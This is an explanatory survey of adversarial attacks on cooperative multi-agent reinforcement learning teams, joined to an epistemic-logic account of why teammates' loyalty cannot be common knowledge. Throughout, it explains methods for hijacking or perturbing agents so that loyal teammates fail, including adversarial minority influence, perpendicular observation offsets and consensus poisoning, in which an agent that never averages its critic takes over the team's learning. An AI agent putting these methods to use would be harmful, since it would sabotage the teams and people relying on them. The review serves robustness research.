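When one member of a five-agent team turns traitor, the other four have to win without its help, so the team would do somewhat worse even if the traitor did nothing. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection to an attack in which one agent misleads its team. The attack's designers had not shown whether the other agents failed because of the traitor's influence or because they had lost an ally. In the paper's own experiments, making one agent act at random severely increased the failure rate.

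Lin and colleagues' figures support the objection. Random actions lowered the team's return by 8.90 points and the most harmful policy lowered it by 10.65, so a Stalker acting randomly did about 84% as much damage as one following the most harmful policy. Losing one unit matters a great deal in an evenly matched battle, and a saboteur can do little further harm to a team that already loses 97% of the time.

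In the Marine battle, however, the loss of one unit's firepower doesn't explain the defeats. Guo and colleagues note that ten Marines with trained policies beat 11 almost every time in the standard version, so ten can be enough to win. In their own version, ten loyal Marines and a traitor faced 11 and won at most two battles out of 32.

But this comparison doesn't prove sabotage either. The ten Marines in the standard battle had trained as a team of ten, whereas the loyal ten in the traitor test had trained as part of a team of eleven and may have relied on the eleventh. Guo and colleagues don't report a test that could separate the two explanations, such as running the same frozen team with the eleventh Marine idle, absent or acting at random, and comparing the results with those for the traitor.

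### What later attacks add

The objection was to Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), an attack that Li, Guo and colleagues designed to make one agent mislead the rest through its actions (*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, 2023). The attacker can't choose which agent it controls, see inside the other agents' networks or alter their observations.

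AMI has to measure how strongly the attacker influences each teammate. An obvious measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing the attacker's action reduces uncertainty about the teammate's next action:

I = H(teammate's next action | state, loyal actions) − H(teammate's next action | state, loyal actions, attacker's action)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An attacker can increase I without doing any harm by acting in step with its teammates, because its action then helps to predict theirs and the second term shrinks. AMI therefore removes the second term. It also trains another learner to pick, for each teammate, the action that would hurt the team most in the long run, and the attacker learns to steer its teammates towards those actions. The paper reports success in StarCraft II, in simulated robot control and, in what it claims is a first, against a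 swarm of real robots.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) exploits the help that teammates give one another. The attack strikes one agent and then the agents that respond. In one StarCraft battle, the second wave hit a unit trying to heal the first victim, another guarding it and two fighting its attacker. The first victim died without the help it needed. The attack requires access to several agents, not just one bad teammate, but it shows that an attacker can target a team's ability to compensate for one failure. *SAJA* (2025) widens the attack in another way, by disturbing both observations and actions.

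Andam and colleagues tested two attacks that need very little knowledge and don't take over any agent. One reads the agents' observations and learns to predict each agent's from the others', then looks for small errors that make the predictions fail. A record of 1,000 steps was often enough to train it. The other, which can't read observations, pushes the agents' readings in different directions. Suppose two agents are chasing a target and each sees the target's coordinates (x, y). Adding (ε, ε) to one agent's reading and (ε, −ε) to the other's shifts the readings in perpendicular directions, so the agents head for different places. Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1 and −1 with mutually perpendicular rows, extend this to more agents and longer observations.

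Across 22 tasks, the version that read observations often matched or beat an attack that learned to imitate the team's policies. It stayed strong when it could reach at least half of the agents. The version that couldn't read observations consistently did more harm than random noise in simulated foraging and warehouse work, but not reliably in three of the six StarCraft battles.

The foraging results also suggest that closer cooperation makes a team easier to disrupt. Agents collect food on a grid, and in some versions they can pick up an item only if they all act on it at once. The table shows how much longer episodes became when each number could be off by as much as 0.2.

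| Grid and field of view | Ordinary version | Version that needs all agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid | 52% | 104% |
| 8 × 8, two squares around the agent | 32% | 139% |
| 10 × 10, whole grid | 12% | 23% |
| 10 × 10, two squares around the agent | 14% | 66% |

In all four pairs, performance fell more in the version that needed every agent, though not at every error size. The largest increase, 286%, occurred in an ordinary version with errors of up to 0.75. Some of the figures for the more cooperative versions had stopped rising by then, probably because the episodes had reached their time limit.

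*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers how the loyal agents might respond. If one drone drifts towards another, the second can move aside. The paper's MinMax attack looks for actions that remain harmful despite such help:

max over the compromised agents' actions, min over the loyal agents' adjustments, of Q(s, a)

In the version that targets safety, Q is the expected penalty for safety violations. The attack chooses the compromised agents' actions together because their effects may not add up. For example, two drones may be safe if one drifts half a metre but collide if both do. The attack then slightly alters the compromised agents' observations to induce the chosen actions.

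The paper also proves an upper bound on the extra safety cost. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents and linearly with the size of the observation changes, though the actual harm may grow more slowly.

### Why trained teams are fragile

A team trained only with loyal partners learns value estimates that become unreliable once a partner fails. Lin and colleagues ran into this when they planned an attack using QMIX's estimates, which are based on the assumption that every agent will choose well. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated team value did less harm than following a policy trained on the real consequences. The loyal agents chose their own actions using networks trained on the same assumption.

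Training with imperfect teammates may help agents cope with a bad one. Li, Mao and colleagues found that MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than MAPPO and HAPPO, a related method for agents with different roles. They attribute this to the random noise that MADDPG adds to actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO explore widely at first, but their policies become more predictable as they converge. Because of the noise, each MADDPG agent also learns alongside slightly unreliable teammates. But more noise didn't help MADDPG in every task, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

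A convention makes a team easy to exploit because its agents become predictable. Suppose one agent in the matching game ignores its partner's past moves and plays A with probability p, where p is at least one half. A loyal partner always plays A, and an adversary that knows the policy always plays B.

| Probability of playing A | Average score with a loyal partner | Average score with the adversary |
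|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

The scores are 100p and 100(1 − p), so every point gained with a loyal partner is a point lost against the adversary. Training for the highest cooperative return leads to the first row. Always playing A is a perfect policy for a loyal team, so the weakness doesn't come from poor training. Gleave and colleagues chose to study contests partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving.

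*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that agents become more predictable, and so easier to attack, when they trust one another to stay within shared safety limits. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's successful attack doesn't by itself show that predictability was the cause.

An agent that remembers past moves could escape the trade-off in the table by playing A until the first mismatch and tossing a coin in every round after that. It would still score 100 with a loyal partner. Against an adversary that always played B, it would lose the first round and score 49.5 on average over the whole game, which is much better than 0. But two agents that have settled on A never see a mismatch, so training gives them no reason to learn this response and doesn't cover what to do when an adversary plays B.

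Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the same thing happens in complex teams, where agents face patterns of interaction they rarely met in training when coordination partly breaks down. This argument is the motivation for their method, but one of their results fits it. Teams trained with broken interactions coped better when some agents were missing.

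Gleave and colleagues found that adversaries produced quite different activity in the victims' networks than normal opponents did. Unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough to defeat the victims, though. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random were also unlike anything in training, yet they won less than 1% of the time in two kinds of contest. In a third, a penalty shootout, they won up to 30–50% of the time. A successful attacker usually has to find the unfamiliar situations in which a policy fails.

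Agents also treat one another's movements as information, so an attacker can mislead them by how it moves. Gleave and colleagues showed this most clearly in a contest where a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The trained adversary won 86% of the time, although it only lay on the ground in odd positions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by physically obstructing it.

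Hiding the blocker also raised the runner's losses against a normal blocker from 47% to 78%, because the runner could no longer see where its opponent was. Hiding a teammate would cause the same problem, since team members need to watch one another to coordinate. Guo and colleagues observed that their traitor hid behind the team and affected its teammates' decisions, but they didn't repeat the battles with the traitor hidden from its teammates' view. The evidence that movements alone can mislead is therefore stronger for opponents than for teammates.

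Agents in a team often run copies of one policy network, which is called parameter sharing. This speeds up learning because each agent's experience trains the whole team. Li, Mao and colleagues found that parameter sharing often lowered performance, both with and without disturbances. They suggest that a shared policy depends on the assumption that every agent behaves alike, which makes it more vulnerable when a disturbance affects other agents.

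The evidence for this explanation is weak, because parameter sharing also reduced ordinary cooperation, especially where agents needed different strategies, as in traffic and power networks. The loss of robustness may therefore come from a poor fit between the policy and the task. Further analysis found that sharing helped when the agents were alike, and the researchers still recommend it for such teams. Security is a more direct reason for caution, because an attacker who copies the network from one captured robot has the policy of every robot in the team.

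### A large study of milder disturbances

Li, Mao and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with drones, three with traffic signals and three with power grids. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or network size) one at a time. This gave 34 configurations, and they trained each with five random seeds.

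Every team was tested without disturbances and under 13 kinds of them. Six affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the environment. The observation and action disturbances ranged from random noise to attacks trained to do the most harm.

For each disturbance, the researchers measured two things. Robustness is the team's return while the disturbance continues. Resilience is its return after the disturbance ends, starting from the state in which the disturbance left it. A traffic system is robust if cars keep moving while a sensor is faulty, and resilient if it can clear the resulting jam after someone repairs the sensor. With one undisturbed test and two measurements for each of 13 disturbances, there were 27 evaluations per team:

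5 seeds × 27 evaluations × 18 tasks × 34 configurations = 82,620 experiments

Teams that cooperated better were also more robust and more resilient, but both correlations weakened as the disturbances did more damage. A designer who expects slightly noisy sensors can therefore do much to protect a team by improving ordinary cooperation, but a high cooperative return is a much weaker predictor of how the team will handle a severe failure. Under severe disturbances, robust teams were not always resilient, so a team that keeps working during a failure may still recover badly from it.

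Robustness to one kind of disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another, whether the two differed in what they disturbed or in how many agents they affected. Li, Mao and colleagues relate this to M3DDPG, an early robust training method. Teams trained with it learned to handle small disturbances to every agent but failed under a large disturbance to one agent.

The study describes these kinds of robustness as "uncorrelated", which overstates the result. Its tests show that correlations between different kinds of disturbance were significantly lower than those within a kind, not that they were zero. For robustness, the difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them was also less clear (p < 0.05) than the difference between disturbing observations, actions and the environment (p < 0.001). The advice to test each kind separately still holds.

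Hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Teams generally did better with a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor. They also did better with Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that passes on a weak signal when its input is negative, whereas the standard version outputs zero. Two techniques made performance worse on average: generalised advantage estimation, which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales the values that the critic learns. Both had been popular because they worked well on other benchmarks.

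Choosing the best settings for each task raised cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. The same settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings for their combined performance on the same three measures.

A similar problem affects the advice to stop training early. The researchers saved the version of each team that had the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience at any point in training, so by that score it could not be worse than the final version. The result does show that a team's robustness can keep changing after its cooperative return has levelled off. But a designer can use this only by testing the team during training, under disturbances chosen in advance.

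The study's attacks on a single agent's actions mixed in only 20% of an adversarial policy, which is its main limitation as evidence about Byzantine failures. It didn't test a full takeover, but the weakening link between cooperation and robustness suggests that a good cooperative return would be an even poorer guide to robustness in that case. Lin et al. and Guo et al. did test full takeovers, and their teams went from winning nearly every battle to losing nearly every one.

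## Why teammates' loyalty cannot be common knowledge

The teams in these experiments had learned to act as if every member would always follow its policy. When a member might be Byzantine, whether that assumption is still justified depends on what the members can know about one another.

### From knowledge to common knowledge

Under the definition in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible run of the system that fits what the agent has observed. Suppose the partner in the matching game has played A for 50 rounds. If the possible runs include a saboteur that waits until round 100, the agent doesn't know that its partner is loyal, because the saboteur would have made the same 50 moves.

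For a group, the definitions build on one another:

- Mutual knowledge of a fact φ, written Eφ, means that every member knows φ.
- E²φ means that every member knows Eφ, E³φ means that every member knows E²φ, and so on.
- Common knowledge, written Cφ, means that all of these hold, without end.

Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show why the higher levels of knowledge matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because she can't rule out that her own forehead is clean, and if it were, Bob would see no mud. If their father keeps asking whether either can prove they are muddy, both will answer no every time.

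Suppose the father first announces to both children that at least one of them is muddy. They still answer no to his first question, but Alice can now reason that Bob would have answered yes if her forehead were clean. Bob can reason the same way about Alice, so both answer yes to the second question. The children already knew what the father told them, but hearing it publicly helped them in a way that being told separately in secret would not have.

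The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978, shows what happens when nobody can make a public announcement. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Unlike in the Byzantine generals problem, both generals are loyal, and only the communication between them is unreliable.

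General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that it did, so he won't attack until B confirms. B then doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, so he needs A to confirm that, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires every level, so no finite number of deliveries is enough.

No cleverer plan can guarantee a joint attack either. Suppose a plan guarantees that the generals attack together after some number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes each earlier message until none are left, so B would have to attack without ever having heard of the attack, which is impossible.

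Halpern and Moses use common knowledge to explain why coordinated attack is impossible. Under any correct plan, whenever the generals attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, Halpern and Moses also show that when message delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge without communication. The generals would therefore need to have this common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses note that processors can start with common knowledge if a designer puts the same information into each of them before they join the system.

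### What training puts in common

Centralised training does this for a learning team. The table lists what a standard team treats as common knowledge and what happens to each item if one member may be Byzantine.

| Assumed fact | Where it comes from | If a member may be Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| The shared reward | The designers use one reward for the whole team | Loyal members still share it, but the Byzantine member may have another goal |
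| The jointly trained policies | One training run produces all of them | Loyal members still have them, and the attacker may have them too |
| The convention in force | The same training run settles on it | It still holds among loyal members |
| Everyone carries out their policy | No training episode contradicts it | It no longer holds |

Most methods leave these assumptions implicit, but *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) builds a method on them. If two agents can see each other and each knows how far the other can see, both can work out which objects they both see, and those objects are common knowledge between them. A third agent that can see both but is seen by neither shares no such knowledge with either.

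Their method, MACKRL, uses this overlap to let agents choose joint actions without communicating. One controller divides the team into pairs, using only what the whole team commonly knows. A second controller then either picks a joint action for each pair, using only what that pair commonly knows, or leaves the two agents to decide separately. Each agent runs its own copy of the controllers. The copies give the same result because they have the same inputs and a shared random seed, so an agent can carry out its half of the joint action without waiting to see the other half.

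Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested MACKRL on three StarCraft II battles, including the one with two Stalkers and three Zealots. It learned with less training than QMIX and reached a similar win rate. They also tested it in a small matrix game where a random error could make the two agents disagree about what was common knowledge. Performance declined gradually as the error rate rose.

That test doesn't cover a Byzantine partner, because both agents still carried out the actions their controllers selected. The paper treats the actions that a shared policy selects as common knowledge, which is correct only if nobody overwrites them. If the controller selects a joint attack for two units and an adversary holds one back, the other still advances, because it has calculated that its partner is advancing too.

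Public-belief methods make a similar calculation about what actions mean. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues credit Nayyar and colleagues (2013) with showing that common knowledge can turn decentralised planning into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only the common knowledge and gives each agent a rule for turning private information into an action. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints and what they play.

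The players share a public belief, which is a probability for each possible set of hidden cards. Before a player acts, they all know the rule that links that player's private information to an action. After the action, they remove every possibility under which the rule would have produced a different action. Suppose the rule is to hint "red" when a partner's card is safe to play and "blue" when it isn't. If the public belief gives the card a 30% chance of being safe, a hint of "red" raises it to 100%. A hijacked player can hint "red" about an unsafe card, and the belief shared by the loyal players then wrongly gives that card a 100% chance of being safe.

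Exploration causes a mild version of this problem even when every agent is loyal. During training, agents sometimes act at random to discover better strategies, and a partner that treats a random action as informative will draw the wrong conclusion. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by showing partners both the action the agent took and the one it would have taken without exploring. In deployment, a hijacked agent's teammates do not see the action its trained policy selected.

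### The argument against relying on loyalty

The case against assuming loyalty has three premises:

1. Following a coordinated plan is best for each member only if the others follow it.
2. If any member may be Byzantine, no member knows that all the others will follow the plan.
3. A fact that the members don't know cannot be common knowledge among them.

It concludes that the plan loses its justification.

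The third premise follows from the definition of common knowledge, which requires every member to know the fact. Common knowledge can also fail when everyone knows the fact. Suppose robots 1 and 2 have each inspected robot 3 and found it sound, but neither saw the other's inspection. Both know that robot 3 is sound, but neither knows that the other knows. If robot 1 joins a three-robot lift only when it expects robot 2 to join, its own inspection isn't enough for it to join.

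The second premise depends on which runs are possible. Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary Dec-POMDP is the special case of their model in which every agent's type is 0, so nobody can be Byzantine. Loyalty is then true in every possible run and is therefore common knowledge from the start. If even one run is possible in which a Byzantine agent's early moves look loyal, the other agents lose this knowledge in every episode, including those in which all the agents are loyal.

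The first premise is too strong. An agent doesn't need certainty in one round of the matching game, because playing A is best whenever its partner is more likely to play A than B. Other tasks require more confidence. Suppose one robot can release a load that another has signaled it will hold. The reward is 1 for a successful transfer, −L for a dropped load, and 0 for not releasing it. If the partner holds the load with probability p, the expected reward for releasing it is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for L = 1 and 99% for L = 99.

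If the first premise did require common knowledge, it would also rule out cooperation that real machines achieve. Halpern and Moses prove that practical distributed systems cannot attain new common knowledge, even when nobody is disloyal, because they cannot guarantee that all their parts change state at exactly the same moment. The argument does show that the team has lost its guarantee, but the team may still be justified in cooperating if its members can be confident enough, and it is unclear whether trained networks need a justification at all.

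### Networks that may know nothing

A trained policy may contain nothing like a belief about teammates, and it will run whether or not anyone can justify it. One could object that such a policy contains no assumption of loyalty, so it can't lose anything when a teammate is disloyal.

Halpern and Moses ascribe knowledge to a processor according to what its observations imply, even if the processor never infers it, so their definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. Under this definition, a network can know that a door is open without knowing that its partner is loyal, just as a person can.

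The objection does show that the designers need to justify the assumption of loyalty, since the network only behaves in ways that fit it. The designers choose policies by their cooperative return, which leaves out some of the episodes the team will face if teammates can be Byzantine.

Designers can sometimes safely assume common knowledge even when the assumption is strictly false. Halpern and Moses call such an assumption internally knowledge consistent if the processors will never encounter anything that contradicts it. This is a weak defence of assuming loyalty in a learning team, because a saboteur that waits for the last round of the matching game contradicts the assumption only when the loyal agent has no choices left to make.

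### When high confidence is enough

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaced certainty with a probability p. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) uses a two-person definition in which a fact is common p-belief if both people give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to the fact that both do so, and so on without end.

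An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, each person gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred that ensures each person gives the fact a probability of at least p. This test avoids checking infinitely many levels of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

Suppose each of two robots independently has a 1% chance of being Byzantine, and a loyal robot is sure of its own loyalty. Whenever both are loyal, each assigns a 99% probability to both being loyal. This event is therefore 0.99-evident, so it is common 0.99-belief whenever it occurs.

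Relying on teammates' probable loyalty works less well in larger teams. If each robot is independently loyal with probability 0.99, a loyal robot in a team of ten assigns a probability of 0.99⁹, or about 91%, to all the others being loyal. In a team of a hundred, the figure is 37%. In the team of ten, releasing a load that all nine others must hold is worth the risk only if the loss from a dropped load is less than about 10.6 times the gain from a successful transfer. In a team of two, the limit is 99 times.

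Confidence about a fact can also fail to become shared, as Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed. Two players each choose A or B. In most games A is the right choice, and in the rest B is. They earn 1 each if both make the right choice and 0 if both make the wrong one. A player who alone chooses B loses 2, while the other gets 0. (The payoffs here are examples, and the result requires only that the loss exceed the gain.)

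Only the first player learns which choice is right. If it is B, the players' computers automatically exchange a message, a confirmation, a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and each player sees how many messages his own computer has sent.

Suppose the first player chooses A whenever A is right. If the second player has received nothing, then A is probably right, so he chooses A. Now suppose B is right, and the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or the reply did, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case the second player chooses A. Choosing B therefore earns the first player at most

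0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51

Choosing A earns at least 0, so the first player chooses A. The same comparison then applies to the second player after one reply, to the first after two messages, and at each later step. Both still choose A after a hundred messages, even though each knows that B is right, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

The result is consistent with Monderer and Samet. In a similar chain of uncertainty, Morris shows that an almost certain event is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Each player always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one step behind, so no event in the chain can support common p-belief. Long strings of "I believe that you believe" are therefore poor evidence of common p-belief. Morris constructs examples in which such strings hold almost all the time, at any chosen level of belief below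 certainty, although common belief above one half never occurs.

Whether players can coordinate depends heavily on how news reaches them. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the original email game result still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. If a base station broadcasts "robot 3 is faulty" directly to two robots, with a 1% chance of missing each, they have common 0.99-belief whenever both receive it. Relaying confirmations between the robots may never produce that level of common belief.

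Shared rewards also weaken the lesson of the electronic mail game for learning teams. Rubinstein's players have separate payoffs, so a cautious player loses nothing when his partner chooses B alone, but in a team both would lose 2. Suppose the first agent always chooses B when B is right, and the second does so whenever it has received at least one message. If the first agent gets no reply, B earns −0.51 on average as before, but A now earns −2 × 0.4975, or about −0.99, so B is the better choice. The team then fails to coordinate only when the first message gets lost.

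Centralised training can find such a joint policy because it evaluates both agents' rules together, but only for the situations it includes. If training never involved a faulty teammate, the agents have no joint rule for sharing or acting on information about one. High confidence in loyalty can therefore justify an ordinary plan when faults are rare and mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't give the agents a way to respond when a fault occurs.

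### What the loyal members can still share

The loyal members of a team may have common knowledge among themselves even if loyalty isn't common knowledge in the whole team. Dwork and Moses (1986), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, studied this for processors that can crash. Suppose at most f processors can crash, and in each synchronised round the processors tell one another everything they know. At least one of the first f + 1 rounds must pass without a new crash. After that round, all the surviving processors hold the same information about how the run began. Each can work this out and knows that the others can too, so by the end of round f + 1 the information is common knowledge among them.

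The generals in the coordinated attack problem can't be sure of acting simultaneously because any of their messages may get lost. Dwork and Moses's processors can rely on messages between working processors, so they can act simultaneously. If many crashes show up at the start, few more can occur, and the survivors can sometimes act after only two rounds.

Describing this precisely is awkward because a processor may not know whether it belongs to the working group. Van der Meyden, in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, uses a conditional form of belief:

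Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(agent i is in S ⇒ φ)

Here S is the set of non-faulty agents and K stands for knowledge, so agent i believes φ if it knows "if I am non-faulty, then φ". A fact is common belief among the non-faulty agents if each believes it in this sense, each believes that they all do, and so on. Dwork and Moses instead used common knowledge among the processors that had not yet failed, though some might fail later. Van der Meyden shows that the two approaches give equivalent conditions for simultaneous agreement after crashes.

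In a learning team, "every loyal member will follow the trained policy" is true by definition, so it can be common knowledge among the loyal members. If they also commonly know that at most one member is Byzantine, they commonly know that at most one will deviate from the policy. This is enough for some tasks, such as five robots pushing a cart that any four can move while the fifth pulls the other way. But if moving the cart takes all five, a loyal robot can't conclude that it will move just from knowing that the loyal ones will push.

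If everyone knew which member was faulty, the others could plan around it. Li and colleagues cite Kalogiannis and colleagues (2022) on this special case. A crashed processor can be identified by its silence, but a Byzantine agent cannot, and most learning teams have no rounds of messages in which agents could compare what they have seen.

### Two loyal robots with different suspects

Suppose robots 1 and 2 are loyal and an attacker controls robot 3. At most one robot can be Byzantine. Each loyal robot initially assigns a 90% probability to no robot being Byzantine and a 5% probability to each of the other two being Byzantine.

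Robot 3 moves in front of robot 1, which leaves its post to avoid a collision. Loyal robots never block one another, so robot 1 can be certain that robot 3 is Byzantine. A wall hides robot 3 from robot 2, which sees only that robot 1 has left its post.

A loyal robot leaves its post in 2% of rounds for ordinary reasons, and a Byzantine one does so in 50%. If robot 3 is Byzantine, it blocks robot 1 in 20% of rounds, which raises robot 1's chance of leaving to about 22%. Robot 2 multiplies the starting probability of each possible explanation by the chance of what it saw if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

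| Robot 2's explanation | Starting probability | Chance that robot 1 leaves | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is Byzantine | 90% | 2% | 33% |
| Robot 1 is Byzantine | 5% | 50% | 46% |
| Robot 3 is Byzantine | 5% | 22% | 20% |

Robot 2 now suspects robot 1 most, although robot 1 is loyal and acted correctly. Both loyal robots have reasoned well from what they saw.

Next, two of the three robots must pull the same lever to open a gate, and the third can't stop them. Under the trained rule, each robot works with the teammate it suspects less. Robots 1 and 2 would use the east lever, and robots 2 and 3 would use the west lever. Robot 1 goes east to meet robot 2, but robot 2 goes west to meet robot 3. Robot 3 does nothing, so the gate stays shut.

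A simpler rule that sent every robot to the east lever would have opened it. The trained rule fails because it treats each robot's private suspicion as if the loyal robots shared it. Robot 2 can't easily correct for this because it doesn't know whether robot 1 was blocked, and robot 1 doesn't know what robot 2 could see behind the wall.

Talking may not help the robots work out who is loyal. Robot 1 can report that robot 3 blocked it, but a hijacked robot 1 would say the same thing. Robot 3 can deny it, which leaves robot 2 in the position of a loyal lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem when one of the three generals is a traitor. A signature would prove only who made the accusation. A camera that both loyal robots trust would resolve the dispute, as would a second witness if at most one robot can lie.

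Robot 1 is 100% sure that robot 3 is Byzantine, while robot 2 gives it a probability of 20%. *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) proves that if two people's probabilities for an event are common p-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − p. Monderer and Samet had earlier proved a looser limit of 2(1 − p). The robots' probabilities differ by 0.8, so they could be common p-belief only if p were 0.2 or less. The robots can disagree this much only because each knows little about what the other thinks.

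Li and colleagues' agents can disagree in the same way. Each calculates its belief about the types from its own history of observations and actions, so two loyal agents that observe different things can form different beliefs.

### The prior that Bayesian methods share

Li and colleagues' Bayesian method replaces the assumption of loyalty with a probability for each possible combination of types. But the method needs a starting distribution, or prior, and the agents' rules fit together only if they all use the same one. In the 1992 reprint of his paper, Rubinstein describes this as a general feature of the method John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 for games with hidden types, in which each player knows his own type and the prior distribution of types is common knowledge. The objection is that such a team still assumes common knowledge of how likely disloyalty is.

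Designers can give every agent the same prior before deployment, just as they install the same convention. The loyal agents then share that prior even if it is inaccurate, and it may still let them coordinate. Making the prior accurate is harder. Records of motor failures may give a reasonable estimate of how often motors fail, but nobody has a comparable record for an attack that has never happened.

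An attacker can also exploit the team's prior. Li and colleagues describe types as assigned by nature, but their threat model lets the attacker choose, at the start of an episode, which agent to control. Suppose the team gives robot 1 a 0.1% chance of being Byzantine and robot 2 a 10% chance. To reach the same level of suspicion, the team needs a likelihood ratio about 111 times as large for robot 1 as for robot 2, so an attacker who knows the prior will choose robot 1.

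A prior of zero is worse, because no evidence can raise it. If the designers rule out two simultaneous traitors, the agents will explain everything they see by one traitor or none, however badly that explanation fits. They will treat "at most one of us is Byzantine" as certain, just as they treated "all of us are loyal" before. Li and colleagues' result on their method's long-run performance requires every type in the model to have a prior above zero, but it does not cover types that the model leaves out.

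According to *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015), a model of hidden types needs only a belief for each type of each agent, and a common prior is an extra condition. Without that condition, two loyal agents could suspect different teammates before either had seen anything, and Neeman's limit on their disagreement would no longer apply. Sun and Wang avoid the prior by judging a team by its worst case, but they also use a central policy, so their agents don't have to agree on a suspect.

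## Byzantine agents during training

In most of the attacks described so far, the team had finished learning before a member became Byzantine. An agent that is Byzantine during training can influence what the others learn, so the loyal agents may serve the attacker even when they follow their trained policies correctly.

A team that trains in its designers' own simulator is exposed only if the attacker gets into the simulator. The risk is greater when agents learn in the field and exchange results over a network.

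### One agent that never moves

In decentralised actor-critic learning, each agent receives a private reward, and the team tries to maximise the average of all members' rewards. No agent can observe that average, so the agents estimate it together. At each step, an agent does the following:

1. It observes the state, the joint action and its own reward r.
2. It adjusts its critic to reduce the error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state.
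3. It sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours.
4. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and those it received.

The agent treats its estimate of the team's reward the same way and uses both estimates to improve its actor. Averaging spreads information about every agent's rewards without revealing any of them directly.

Suppose five agents each hold a number as their estimate. Four loyal agents start at 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the fifth starts at 0. Every agent receives the others' estimates and gives each of the five values a weight of one fifth. The table compares a fifth agent that averages like the rest with one that never changes its estimate, leaving out the learning in step 2.

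| Round | Loyal estimates if the fifth agent averages | Loyal estimates if it stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.1 |

The loyal agents' estimate shrinks by a fifth in every round after the first because they keep adjusting it toward that of a Byzantine agent, which does not adjust in return.

Learning from their own rewards slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the loyal agents' true rewards average 10, and before each averaging step each agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards its own reward. Their estimates then settle at 8α/(0.2 + 0.8α), which is about 2.9 for α = 0.1 and 0.4 for α = 0.01. Convergence proofs for these algorithms require the step size α to shrink towards zero, so the influence of the loyal agents' own rewards shrinks towards zero too.

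*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) analyses a full learning algorithm in which an adversary learns from its own rewards but skips the averaging step. It proves that, with linear value functions and a single adversary, every agent's critic converges with probability 1 to the adversary's. The actors rely on those critics, so the whole team learns policies that locally maximise the adversary's return. By falsifying its own reward, the adversary can also choose what the team pursues.

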